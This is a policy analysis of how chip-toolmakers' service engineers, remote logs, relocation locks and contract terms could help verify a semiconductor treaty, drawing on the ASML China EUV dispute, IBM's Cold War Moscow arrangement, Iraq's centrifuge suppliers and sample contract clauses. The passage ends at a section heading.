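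Liu (2026) writes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that the story met with ridicule. The Dutch government was more careful. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to defend Dutch export controls, and on 2 July told The Economist that the government was not investigating the claim. A day later, an official preparing answers for parliament wrote that Bloomberg's article had shared "rumours" (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen*, 2026). In the answers of 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that the authorities act when they have reason to, and that they currently had none. He would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence. Neither government appears to have published anything more on the claim.

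### Why the count did not settle it

A tool register works by accounting for every machine ever made. ASML told American officials that it had produced 340 machines, which matches its count of 314 in use and 26 decommissioned. The entries are based on shipping papers, ASML's online monitoring of the machines, and its engineers' handling of components in customers' fabs. For anyone who trusts ASML, this is strong evidence that no complete ASML machine is in China.

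But the officials who doubted ASML thought it was acting in bad faith. Every entry in the register came from ASML, so they had no more reason to believe the register's count than ASML's denial. A treaty verifier would be in the same position if a toolmaker's home state were a suspect, or if one treaty party believed the toolmaker was protecting a good customer.

Inspectors could check the register by visiting the machines. If one of the 340 were missing, they would have to check 306 at random for a 90 percent chance of discovering it. If ten were missing, checking about 70 would give the same chance of finding at least one missing. With so few machines, inspectors might as well check them all. They should also compare ASML's production with deliveries from its suppliers, in case the company had built a machine and left it off the register.

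Accounting for every machine ASML built would not settle the whole accusation. Some industry experts told The Economist that EUV components might have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, and a register of complete machines doesn't list loose components. It also omits machines that ASML didn't build. The Economist cited a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year, but that it had not yet made a working chip. American intelligence may have detected signs of this machine and mistaken it for one of ASML's, though nobody has shown that it did.

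The secrecy of the evidence also made the accusation harder to check. ASML could have investigated a serial number, a building or a date, but without such details it could only issue a general denial. Its engineers in China would have been of limited help. Fouquet told Loizos that the company keeps its staff there away from EUV technology, documents and training. This protects the technology, but it also means that they may not recognise an EUV component.

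### Machines that lock when somebody moves them

Japanese makers of machine tools, which cut and shape metal, have dealt with a similar problem by building a check into the machine. These tools can make weapons parts, and a buyer may resell one to someone the maker would never have supplied. Mazak, one of these companies, began fitting relocation detectors to all its new machines, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. Moving a machine trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak. The president of Mazak's American company accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with the device.

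DMG MORI, another machine-tool maker, says in *Export Control* that it puts GPS-based detectors on all its machines. Before anybody can start a machine, export-control staff register the coordinates of the intended site and the name of the employee who will go there. The employee takes a new GPS reading on site and confirms that it matches the registered coordinates. If somebody moves the machine without permission, it stays locked. The owner therefore has to let the employee in to get a working machine, but the procedure makes the employee a witness only to the machine's location.

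The owner also makes promises to the Japanese government. Under the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), an owner may have to consult the Japanese exporter before moving, reselling or exporting a machine. These promises last until the owner uses up or scraps the machine. The association says that if the owner breaks them, the government may block it from buying new Japanese machines, and it may also lose service on other machines that were not involved in the breach.

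A treaty could require similar locks on new chip tools, but fitting them to existing ones would be harder. Some chipmakers follow a "copy exact" policy of avoiding any change to a tool that might affect the process, and Burggraaf found that this was already an obstacle to remote diagnostics. GPS signals are also weak indoors. False alarms would be expensive. The lock described in the association's notice also engages after strong vibration, so an earthquake in Taiwan might stop a whole row of scanners until their maker could unlock them. A state with the machine and plenty of time would also try to bypass the lock.

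### Switching off a lithography machine remotely

ASML may be able to stop some machines itself. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML had reassured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan (carried by the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*). The sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC’s EUV machines* noted that nobody had disclosed how the shutdown would work.

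A relocation detector automatically stops a machine that has been moved, and the machine can't restart without its maker's permission, so cutting the network doesn't help whoever moved it. A remote shutdown works only if the command reaches the machine. If an invader cut the connection first, the machine would keep running unless ASML had designed it to stop when it lost contact, which the report leaves unclear. Even if it kept running, it would not run for long, because EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to Bloomberg's sources.

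The report covered only EUV machines, so it is not evidence that ASML could switch off the DUV machines in China. A verifier might not want ASML to have that ability. If the link that carries logs to the toolmaker can also carry a command to stop the fab, the host state has a strong reason to cut it, even in peacetime and even if the state has nothing to hide. A connection that can only send data out would be a better way to collect logs for a treaty.

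### Cut links, altered logs and unconnected tools

The customer usually controls the remote link and can easily cut it, and service contracts or the host state's laws may also forbid the fab to share the data. Some customers would cut the link just because they suspected the toolmaker. After a book about ASML appeared in November 2025, ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) rejected any suggestion that the company had offered to act on a government's behalf. A toolmaker that sells to both sides of a dispute has to avoid looking like an informant. If a treaty made the toolmaker's reporting open and applied it to every party's fabs, the company would at least not be suspected of reporting secretly.

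Altering logs is harder than cutting a link, but a state that controls the building can try. It might change the logs before they leave the tool, or replay a recording of normal work while the machine does something else. It can't easily change the data the toolmaker has already received, so the false data has to be consistent with those earlier records. A sudden fall in exposures with no fall in part orders would also look odd.

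Even an accurate record can become outdated. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* says that, for computer security, a fab needs to know whether a tool still matches its approved configuration after years of repairs, upgrades and remote support, which a supplier's declaration can't show. Similarly, a verifier who knew only what software a scanner had on delivery couldn't tell whether it had changed since.

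The largest gap is probably the tools that were never connected. ASML's claim that it can detect lost contact covered its EUV machines, which it makes in small numbers and services constantly, but not its thousands of other machines, some of which are old or resold. If an independent firm services a resold immersion scanner in a building with no remote link, the register may show only the first buyer's address.

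### When silence is a signal

A missing signal is informative only if the verifier had good reason to expect one. Networks fail, fabs update their firewalls, and a customer may disconnect a tool while it is idle. The verifier would need to distinguish these cases from one in which a tool is being moved to an undeclared fab.

Lost contact with a scanner is much stronger evidence of diversion when it is followed by a refusal to admit an engineer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty covers 1,000 connected scanners, and each loses contact for more than a day twice a year for innocent reasons. The verifier then gets 2,000 false alarms a year. If a state also diverts three scanners, only about one alarm in 670 is real. Now suppose the toolmaker sends an engineer after each alarm, and in 98 percent of the innocent cases the engineer gets in within two weeks and finds the scanner where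 it should be. That leaves 40 false alarms and three real ones, or about one real case in 14, and inspectors could follow up all 43. In practice, false alarms would probably also far outnumber diversions, because innocent faults are common and diversions are rare.

How long a machine is out of contact also matters. Nobody could dismantle and remove a 180-tonne EUV machine during an hour's network fault, but they might during a month without contact. If the last log entries show one fault after another, the machine has probably broken down, whereas an orderly shutdown with no fault beforehand could mean that somebody was preparing to move it. If one scanner stops sending data while its neighbours continue, the fab's network is probably not the cause.

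### Checking the logs against an engineer's account

An engineer can expose false data by doing ordinary work at a known time. If the engineer opens a scanner at 2:10 p.m. to replace a part, data from the toolmaker's remote link should show the scanner stopping at about that time. If the data shows it printing wafers all afternoon, somebody is sending false data. The engineer doesn't need to know about the test, because the verifier can compare the service report with the log afterwards.

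Counters allow a slower check. In the earlier example of a ten-scanner fab, each scanner ran for 504 hours a month, which at 330 wafers an hour is about 166,000 exposures. If the fab reported only half of these, after six months the total on the machine's counter would be half a million higher than the total in the log. An engineer who wrote down the counter reading at each visit would expose the difference, unless the fab had also changed the counter. In that case, the fab would have to explain why parts were wearing out twice as fast as the log implied.

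The toolmaker can also use logs to check the engineer's reports. An engineer under pressure from the host state might report finding a scanner in its usual place when it had been gone for months. The toolmaker could look for signs that the visit took place, such as a login at the tool, a stoppage or a part change. Some fabs record user actions badly, so the absence of these signs wouldn't prove that the engineer had lied, but it would be a good reason to send somebody else.

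An engineer's report and the tool's logs are not fully independent evidence. An engineer who copies a number from a screen is repeating the tool's own data, so if the fab has altered that data, the report will agree with the false log. The verifier should give more weight to what the engineer saw without relying on the tool's computer, such as a worn part, a serial number on the frame or an empty space where a scanner used to stand.

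## Have suppliers' staff been used as monitors or witnesses before?

In 1975 American officials drew up a plan for IBM's staff in Moscow to sign a monthly statement of how a Soviet customer was using its computer, based on the computer's records. This is probably the closest precedent for requiring service engineers to report. Other cases are less similar: the German engineers who helped Iraq build centrifuges, the companies that tell inspectors about suspicious orders, and a disputed claim that ASML offered to have its engineers report on Chinese customers.

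### IBM's engineers in Moscow

During the Cold War, American companies needed an export licence to sell powerful computers to the Soviet Union. The government had little idea what happened after it issued an ordinary licence. Basiuk (1982), in *The Monitoring of Technology Transfer to the USSR*, found that exporters had to report what they had shipped only when the licence expired, which could be two years after issue for goods and four for technical data. The Commerce Department office that enforced the rules had 52 people, few of them inspectors.

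The government wanted more from the seller when the computers were among the largest. In July 1975, Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, sent the Commerce Secretary an interagency task force's report on IBM's proposed sale of a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency (Ellsworth 1975, *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*). One mainframe would handle bookings as they came in, while a second ran background jobs and served as a spare. The larger model had a processing rate of 43, above the 32 that the Western allies normally allowed. Bookings would use only part of this capacity, and the task force worried that the rest would go to military work.

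The task force first looked for a technical solution. Weapons design needs floating-point arithmetic but a booking system doesn't, and IBM thought it could disable this feature for about $50,000. But every machine came with all its options built in, and the installer activated the ones the customer had chosen. Soviet technicians could have restored the feature with a small disc and a slight change to the wiring. Slowing the machine down would have required about $3 million of software work. The task force concluded that no practical change to the processors would prevent misuse, and turned to IBM's staff.

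Under the proposed licence terms, Intourist would certify that it would use the equipment only for civil purposes. IBM's Western representatives would have free access at all times. They would be stationed at Intourist for at least three years after the larger machine went into service, and for longer if Intourist's own work still took up less than 75 percent of the system's time. The computer would have to run IBM's operating system, which kept accounts of its use.

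Intourist would then prepare a monthly report for the US embassy. It would divide each processor's hours into categories such as maintenance, software development, scheduled use and idle time, and show how many of those hours IBM staff had been present. An IBM representative would countersign the report to certify that they had been present when the computer generated the figures. IBM would also send Washington a monthly report on the training of Soviet staff, any movement of equipment or spare parts, and whether the computers still seemed to be doing approved work.

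The two reports would have made lying harder. Intourist couldn't change the figures without deceiving the IBM representative or persuading them to sign something false, and IBM had a separate channel for reporting anything its staff noticed. But IBM had to explain what a processor had been doing in its staff's absence only if they were away for more than 25 percent of the hours it was switched on, so a machine that ran all month could go unobserved for 180 hours without an explanation.

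IBM's support was also the means of enforcement. If the US government suspected a significant diversion and got no satisfactory explanation, it could order IBM to withdraw its staff and stop all support. After the first year, IBM would keep no more than four months of spare parts on site, and it would take back the major assemblies it replaced. The terms also restricted how much IBM could teach Soviet maintenance engineers. The stated aim was to limit technology transfer, but the restriction would also have kept Intourist dependent on IBM, making the threat of withdrawal more serious.

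The task force took no position on whether to approve the sale, and Ellsworth had "serious doubts". An IBM trip report in the archive of the Computer History Museum (2020) lists the smaller of the two mainframes at Intourist, so at least part of the system seems to have arrived. The 1975 document is good evidence of what officials thought a supplier's staff could monitor, but it doesn't show whether any IBM engineer ever caught a diversion.

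### What the engineers would have missed

The task force acknowledged that it saw no way to stop the KGB, the Soviet security service, from using the system alongside Intourist's genuine work. The KGB had received a daily machine-printed list of arriving tourists since 1961, and the same hotel guest list could be used for both bookings and surveillance. A service engineer would face the same problem in a declared fab that switched from phone processors to AI chips, because the same scanners can make both.

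Military use of the standby computer was easier to detect because it would take up hours that somebody had to account for. Even so, the task force said only that a substantial diversion "would stand some chance of being detected" with accounting software and regular reports. The task force put the chance very low for anyone relying on outward observation alone.

It also warned against relying on such safeguards in too many places. Suppose each monitored site has a 5 percent chance of a serious diversion that nobody notices. That risk might be acceptable at one site, but across 20 independent sites the chance of at least one such diversion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but a chip treaty would probably cover well over 20 fabs.

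The US government chose to block some computer sales. *Time* reported that President Carter at first favoured selling the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, a large Control Data computer, but had second thoughts, and the Commerce Department denied the licence. Refusal did not always work either. *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) reports that Russia had bought 16 IBM supercomputers for a nuclear weapons laboratory after the United States refused a licence. Safeguards written into a licence can't cover a machine that arrives without one. Similarly, a duty that applied only to tools under a service contract would miss tools that had no such contract.

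China resisted all checks for longer. Until June 1998 it blocked American officials from visiting high-performance computers after delivery. An agreement then let the United States ask to see some of them, within limits, but a visit could confirm only where a computer was, not what it was doing. IBM's resident staff in Moscow would have been better placed to find out what a computer was doing, since they could have asked for the documentation for whatever programs were running.

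### The Cray in New Delhi

India accepted closer supervision than China did, and came to resent it. It wanted a two-processor Cray XMP-24 for weather forecasting, but Washington considered that model too advanced to sell. In October 1987 the two governments signed agreements for a less powerful one (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that the United States sold the machine under strict conditions, barred its use in space and nuclear research, and kept it under "direct us security" until 1994. That phrase could mean Cray's employees or government guards, so the case is better evidence about constant supervision than about suppliers' staff.

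The supervision seems to have stopped at least one attempt at military use. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had tried to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reports that Cray's officials cited the story as proof that the safeguards worked. Neither side was neutral, since Cray's officials were defending a lost sale and the Indian press was complaining of American high-handedness. But the story is more believable because they had opposite reasons for telling it.

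The lost sale was a second Cray, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to stop India using it to design nuclear weapons, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. By then it had spent about the same sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which it could use in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. The Param linked up to 256 small, ordinary computers. Auerbach reported that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and that 14 buyers had taken one, including two Russian research institutes.

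Cray's director of international trade affairs blamed the US government for creating a competitor, and said the company's technical lead could not overcome India's anger at giving up control over how it used the machine. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had been right. The delay probably drove India away as much as the supervision did, and India might have built the Param anyway.

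How much this should worry the drafters of a chip treaty depends on what they expect supervision to achieve. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), written for the US Congress, described a middle position in the export debate of the time. Under this view, a Communist state could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, so controls succeeded if they made this slower or more expensive. By that standard, the Cray conditions did reasonably well for a few years. But the seller's bargaining power was shrinking. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found that American computer makers faced increasingly strong competition from Europe, Japan and several newly industrialised countries. Linked cheap processors were also a good substitute for a Cray in some kinds of work. Nobody has found a comparable substitute for an EUV machine, so toolmakers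 can probably insist on more than Cray could.

Supervision can also end because the definition of what requires it changes. An American interagency group voted against sending a Cray supercomputer to a secret site in Israel, where no American could have checked on it. Washington then stopped classifying computers below 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as supercomputers. The Israeli machine fell below the new threshold and no longer needed a security plan, so the sale could go ahead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. If a chip treaty tied engineers' duties to a list of advanced tools, toolmakers and their customers would have reason to press for a shorter list.

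### The engineers who helped Iraq

In Iraq, suppliers were accomplices in the nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors learned about their work only afterwards. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq admitted that year that it had been developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind used in bombs. But it played down the scale of the effort and hid much of the foreign help.

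Some of that help came from Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had all worked on centrifuges for the German company MAN Technologie. Another German firm, H+H Metalform, sold Iraq machines for shaping rotors, the part of a centrifuge that spins. Schaab supplied carbon-fibre rotors and secret design documents.

Resolution 687 bound Iraq but gave the inspectors no power to compel German engineers to talk. The first breakthrough came when the German government gave the IAEA details of what Iraq had bought. When inspectors raised these purchases in January 1992, Iraq admitted to acquiring materials and parts for several thousand centrifuges, including about 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for rotors. Iraq said it had already destroyed them and showed the inspectors the remains.

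The German information worked because it was specific. Iraq could dispute an inspector's opinion of its intentions more easily than it could explain away an order for 100 tonnes of an unusual steel. A treaty party would have similar difficulty explaining away a missing scanner with a known serial number.

Supplier information still left large gaps. Iraq gave a much fuller account, including of its foreign helpers, only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. The engineers had little reason to fill those gaps, since the most useful things they knew were also evidence against them. One of them, Schaab, went to Brazil, and a German court convicted him of treason in 1999.

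Most service engineers would be in a different position, because they do lawful work for a customer their employer knows about. A better comparison is someone who leaves a toolmaker to work in an undeclared fab, or the former ASML engineers who reportedly built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. These people would know far more than a visiting repair engineer, but a verifier who wanted their information would need to offer them something, such as protection from prosecution.

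### Companies that report suspicious enquiries

Since the mid-2000s, the IAEA has also asked manufacturers, working through governments, to report suspicious enquiries before a sale takes place. It began doing this, and set up a unit to study nuclear trade, in response to the exposure of the network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network had bought parts from ordinary engineering firms in several countries, some of which didn't know what the parts were for.

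Companies report suspicious requests to the IAEA voluntarily. A company might forward an email from an unknown trading firm that wants an unusual quantity of vacuum pumps and won't name the final user. The most valuable reports are often about orders the company refused, because a refused order leaves no export record and the buyer will probably try another supplier. If manufacturers in three countries report similar requests, the IAEA may detect a purchasing effort that none of them could have recognised alone.

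The programme supplements what states must report. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA broader information and access, a state must report its exports of certain nuclear equipment, but not requests for the equipment that were refused. The IAEA keeps what companies tell it confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often a tip has led to a discovery.

Toolmakers could run a similar scheme for chip tools fairly cheaply. They and the independent parts dealers could report suspicious requests, such as one for scanner parts from a company that has never owned a scanner. An undeclared fab would need a source of spare parts, so these reports might reveal something that engineers on site would miss.

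Voluntary reporting would probably work much less well for service visits than for orders. A manufacturer that has already rejected a strange order loses little by telling the IAEA about it. But a toolmaker that reports something odd its engineer noticed in a fab could lose the service contract to a rival that kept quiet, and that customer may have gone on paying for another 20 years. If there were to be any reporting, toolmakers would have good reason to want it required of all of them equally.

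### The offer that ASML denies

In November 2025 Baazil and Koc, two journalists who had covered ASML for Bloomberg, claimed that the company had proposed a role close to that of monitor or witness for its engineers in China. Their book, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"; Baazil and Koc, 2025), describes the struggle between governments over ASML's technology. Its fifth chapter is titled "Een buitengewoon voorstel" ("An extraordinary proposal").

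Tom's Hardware's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* summarised the claim from a report on the Dutch news site NL Times. In January 2023 the Dutch and American governments agreed to restrict sales of DUV machines to China, starting that September. Until then, under an informal understanding, ASML would deliver only a limited number of machines already under contract. According to the book, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, sold more than this, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte warned him that he was entering dangerous territory. Washington also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China. Wennink allegedly suggested that ASML keep servicing them and have its engineers report on developments at their customers. The book quotes a senior US official saying that ASML could be Washington's "eyes and ears in China".

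ASML rejected this account on 20 November 2025. It called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorect but significantly misleading", and said the same of any claim that it had knowingly broken an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government. ASML had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate and damaging to its reputation, and it reserved the right to take further action. It said it follows all applicable laws and export controls.

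The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than 100 people on condition of anonymity, and that their important revelations always rest on several sources and never on one side's word alone. ASML did not cooperate with the book, though Baazil and Koc found sources inside the company. An opinion piece in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips questioned the sourcing of the related story about the informal limit on sales. ASML would have to deny such an offer even if it had made one, because its Chinese customers would want to know. The "eyes and ears" remark comes from an American official, so it is better evidence of what Washington hoped for than of what Wennink said. Wennink may also have mentioned the idea in passing, and somebody in the room may have taken it as an offer.

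Even on the book's account, this was a proposal. The book doesn't establish that an ASML engineer ever reported on a customer under such a deal, and no licence or treaty is known to have required it. If Wennink made the offer, it didn't end the argument over servicing. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the United States was still pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from maintaining some of the machines it had sold to China.

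### Open or secret reporting

Intourist would have known what IBM's staff were going to report, because it would have helped write the reports. The arrangement that Baazil and Koc describe would presumably have been useful to the US government only while the Chinese fabs didn't know about it.

Secrecy helps whoever is collecting the information, because a fab that doesn't know its visitors are reporting won't bother to hide things from them. If it knows, it can clear a room before the engineer arrives, or save its prohibited work for the hours when nobody is watching, as Intourist could have done with its 180 hours a month.

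But a secret arrangement is hard to keep up across thousands of machines and employees, and after a single leak the toolmaker could lose access to every fab in the country. The disputed ASML story was damaging enough to need a public denial within days, even with no proof that anybody had reported anything. A secret arrangement also gives a host state an excuse to treat ordinary engineers as spies. And the verifier would find it hard to use what it learned. Inspectors could confront Iraq with Germany's purchase records, but a verifier with a secret source in a fab might have to choose between confronting the state and protecting the engineer.

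Secret reporting also can't deter cheating by a state that doesn't know about it. For a treaty, deterrence probably matters more than the occasional surprise discovery, so the duty to report should be public. The verifier could still keep some details secret, such as which service reports it will compare with the tool's logs.

### Reporting at the time or testifying later

IBM's staff would have reported every month, while the customer still needed their help. If something looked wrong, Washington could have withdrawn support before much harm was done. But engineers who report on a customer every month also have to keep working with that customer. They may soften a report to keep the peace, or because they have come to like the people they work with.

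Staff who have left can speak more freely, but by then it may be too late to stop the cheating. Iraq was still giving new information about its centrifuges more than four years after the Gulf War. The delay did less damage than it might have because Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions, with inspectors in the country. A similar delay would do more damage under a chip treaty, since even three hidden scanners in an otherwise complete fab could print millions of AI dies in two years.

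Late testimony is still useful for working out how many chips a state has already made, which a verifier would need to know before agreeing on a new limit. The best time to interview engineers may be soon after their postings end, when they no longer depend on the customer and can use the toolmaker's service records to refresh their memory.

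## What do service contracts let engineers disclose?

An engineer may still be unable to answer a verifier's questions after finishing a posting, because confidentiality obligations usually outlast the job. For example, Applied Materials' standard terms of sale (2025) include a confidentiality clause that survives the end of the contract. An engineer's freedom to disclose depends partly on the terms that the toolmaker and the fab agreed, perhaps years earlier.

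### Which contracts are public

Most contracts between toolmakers and Chinese fabs are not public. The best substitutes are toolmakers' standard terms and a few supply agreements that listed companies have filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Standard terms show what a toolmaker asks for, which may not be what a large customer accepts. According to Applied Materials' *Terms and Conditions* web page, a separately signed agreement takes precedence over the standard terms. KLA's *General Terms* (2019) for American customers are only a rough guide to what Chinese fabs sign, because KLA has a separate edition for China. ASML's *General Terms and Conditions of Purchase for goods and services* cover its purchases from suppliers, not its sales to fabs.

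The filed agreements show the terms a powerful customer can obtain. Intel (2003) signed one with Cascade Microtech and another in 2007 with Delta Design, whose parent company, Cohu (2007), filed it. Both suppliers made equipment for testing chips, not for processing wafers. But Intel used much of the same wording in both agreements, so it probably asked makers of wafer-processing tools for similar terms.

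| | Applied Materials, 2025 | KLA, US edition, 2019 | Intel and Cascade, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Marked documents; things said or shown, if the fab confirms it in writing within 30 days; the work itself | Anything marked, or confidential by its nature | Anything marked, or notified in writing within 48 hours |
| Disclosure required by law | Allowed, with notice to the customer | No exception | Left to a separate non-disclosure agreement |
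| Governing law for service | Depends on which subsidiary sold it | California | Delaware |
| Disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco | Arbitration in San Francisco | Mediation, then court |

### Three promises of secrecy

An engineer's employment agreement typically forbids them to reveal the secrets of the employer or its customers, even after they leave. Toolmakers have little choice but to require this, since both Applied Materials and KLA promise to share a customer's confidential information only with people who have a duty to protect it. An engineer who breaks the agreement risks being fired or sued by the employer.

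The toolmaker makes the second promise, to the fab. Under both Intel agreements, the supplier's staff may not use proprietary information they have "happened upon" while working. The 2003 agreement also bars them from sharing Intel's secrets with colleagues who don't need that information for the job. If a treaty required engineers to report to their employer, who would then report to the verifier, a clause like this could block the first report.

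The engineer may make the third promise on arriving at the fab. Intel can require visiting staff to sign a separate access agreement before it lets them in. Applied Materials rejects any such document unless it is attached to the original price quotation. That helps the company in a dispute with the fab, but the host state's law might still bind the engineer who signed.

Site rules also limit what an engineer can see. Under the 2003 agreement, the supplier's staff may work only in designated areas, and Intel can order anyone who breaks the rules off the premises. An engineer who reports a production line outside those areas may first have to explain how they got there.

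Even so, the same agreement provides for reporting close to what a verifier would want. If Intel asks, the supplier's on-site engineer must report every week on how much each system was used, what it produced and which spare parts it needed. Intel may also interview the supplier's staff, though only about their qualifications. Engineers can evidently write such reports for the factory as part of their ordinary work.

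### Who controls the tool's data

Applied Materials requires its customers to provide data from their tools to support its services. It may use the data for benchmarking and product development, and may disclose it only in a form that doesn't let outsiders identify the customer. That limit makes the disclosed data nearly useless to a verifier, who needs to know which fab it came from. The confidentiality clause has an exception for disclosure required by law, but the data clause doesn't, so anyone drafting a reporting duty should add one.

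Replaced parts are simpler to disclose because, under the same terms, they become the property of Applied Materials. The company could show a verifier a worn part without handing over the fab's property, though it would still have to be careful about revealing where the part came from.

Records may not survive long enough for a verifier to see them. Under KLA's American terms, customers can demand that KLA return or destroy their confidential information once the work no longer requires it. A fab about to cheat could end its contract and then make this demand. The 2003 Intel agreement, by contrast, requires the supplier to keep complete records of its services for five years. A treaty would need a similar rule for every toolmaker.

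### An engineer sees an undeclared production line

Suppose Applied Materials sends an engineer to repair an etch tool in a declared fab. On the way to the tool, the engineer passes an open door and sees a production line that the fab left out of its declaration. A month later, when the engineer is home, a verifier asks what else was in the building.

Under Applied Materials' standard terms, a hidden production line is probably not confidential. Something the fab merely shows an engineer is confidential only if the fab says so at the time and sends a written summary within 30 days, and a fab hiding a line is unlikely to describe it in writing. But the work done under the contract is confidential, so the engineer might be free to describe the line but not to explain why they were there. The fab could easily deny a sighting reported without a date or a reason for the visit.

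KLA's American terms are stricter. They protect anything a person should recognise as confidential by its nature, and a hidden production line surely qualifies. KLA's lawyers could argue that the clause covers only what one party "discloses" to the other, and that nobody disclosed the line. Intel's ban on using what visitors happen upon leaves much less room for that argument.

Applied Materials may disclose confidential information when "Law" or a tribunal with jurisdiction requires it. The contract defines "Law" broadly enough to include international law, which helps a treaty's drafters. But a verifier's question is not in itself a legal requirement, so if the engineer is free to refuse, the exception doesn't apply and answering could be a breach. The toolmaker would need a law that compels an answer, probably a statute of its home state. KLA's American terms have no such exception, so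 KLA would have to rely on more general clauses that require both parties to obey applicable laws and cancel any illegal provision. These would probably be enough if a court clearly ordered disclosure, but they give the fab more grounds to object.

The exception also creates a problem for the verifier, because Applied Materials must tell the fab about the disclosure as soon as reasonably possible, give it a chance to object and cooperate with its efforts to do so. This warning would give the fab time to stop the line or disguise what it makes. If only three engineers had visited that month, the fab could also guess who had talked. The Intel agreements require ten business days' warning before a company discloses the agreement itself, which would be plenty of time to hide paperwork and replace wafers. A law that compels an answer should therefore also forbid the toolmaker from warning the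 fab, at least until inspectors have visited.

The law governing a contract for parts and service depends on which Applied Materials company made the sale, not on the engineer's nationality. Chinese law applies if the seller was one of the group's two Chinese companies, Hong Kong law if its Singapore company sold to a customer in China, and Californian law if the seller was the American parent. In a dispute, three arbitrators in San Francisco could therefore have to apply Chinese law to a disclosure that American law required. The contract's definition of law doesn't rank one country's laws above another's.

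Both sides must keep the arbitration secret, so if a toolmaker lost, other toolmakers might never learn of it. To protect its confidential information, the fab can also go directly to a court with jurisdiction, and a court in the host state might give little weight to an American statute.

How much the toolmaker would have to pay depends largely on the contract. Suppose inspectors close the line, the fab loses $500 million, and it had paid $3 million for the service over the previous year. Applied Materials' terms exclude lost profits and lost production and cap any claim at what the customer paid, so the company would owe at most $3 million if the governing law allows such a cap. KLA's American terms lift the cap for breaches of confidentiality, so arbitrators could in principle award the fab its whole loss and its legal costs. They might be reluctant to compensate a fab for getting caught,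 but the line may have been legal under the host state's law.

These limits protect the toolmaker, not the engineer. If the fab sued the engineer personally for breaking an agreement signed on entering the site, Applied Materials' liability cap might not apply.

### Writing the duty into contracts

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if the fab agreed to the reporting in advance. A contract clause could let the toolmaker and its staff give the verifier each tool's model, serial number, location and running hours, and report any production line of a kind the treaty defines. The clause would have to override anything the engineers sign at the gate and remove the duty to warn the customer. It should also give the engineers the right to rely on it, because Applied Materials' standard terms create rights only for the company and the customer.

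Toolmakers could make the clause a condition of sale. Applied Materials already sets similar conditions to enforce European Union sanctions on Russia and Belarus. The customer must promptly report anything that could undermine compliance and answer the company's questions within two weeks. If the customer breaks the rules, Applied Materials can end the contract and demand a penalty of 20 percent of the contract's value. The deadlines and the penalty would suit a chip treaty well. But the customer reports only to the toolmaker, so a treaty version would also need the customer's consent for the toolmaker to pass the information on.

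A home state could instead refuse an export licence for any sale whose contract lacks the clause, so the toolmaker couldn't bargain the clause away to win an order. ZEISS's *General Terms and Conditions of Sales* (2020) already allows the German optics company to suspend or end a contract if the customer fails to supply documents that export-control rules require. But this approach would miss tools that don't need a licence and all those already delivered.

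Warranties, maintenance and spare parts give the toolmaker some influence after delivery. Under KLA's *Hardware Maintenance Terms* (2019) for China, de-installing a tool immediately ends its maintenance cover. Cover resumes only after KLA inspects the tool and confirms that enough staff are available at the new location. The customer's payments for the tool stop on the day of de-installation, so an honest customer has a financial reason to tell KLA about a move. A treaty could add the condition that the new address belongs to a declared fab.

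Spare parts would probably matter more than warranties. Applied Materials' standard warranty on a tool lasts 12 months after acceptance, while a fab may keep ordering parts for decades. The toolmaker could ask for the tool's serial number and current location with each order. A dishonest customer could give the old address, but an engineer's visit could expose that lie.

### Contracts already signed

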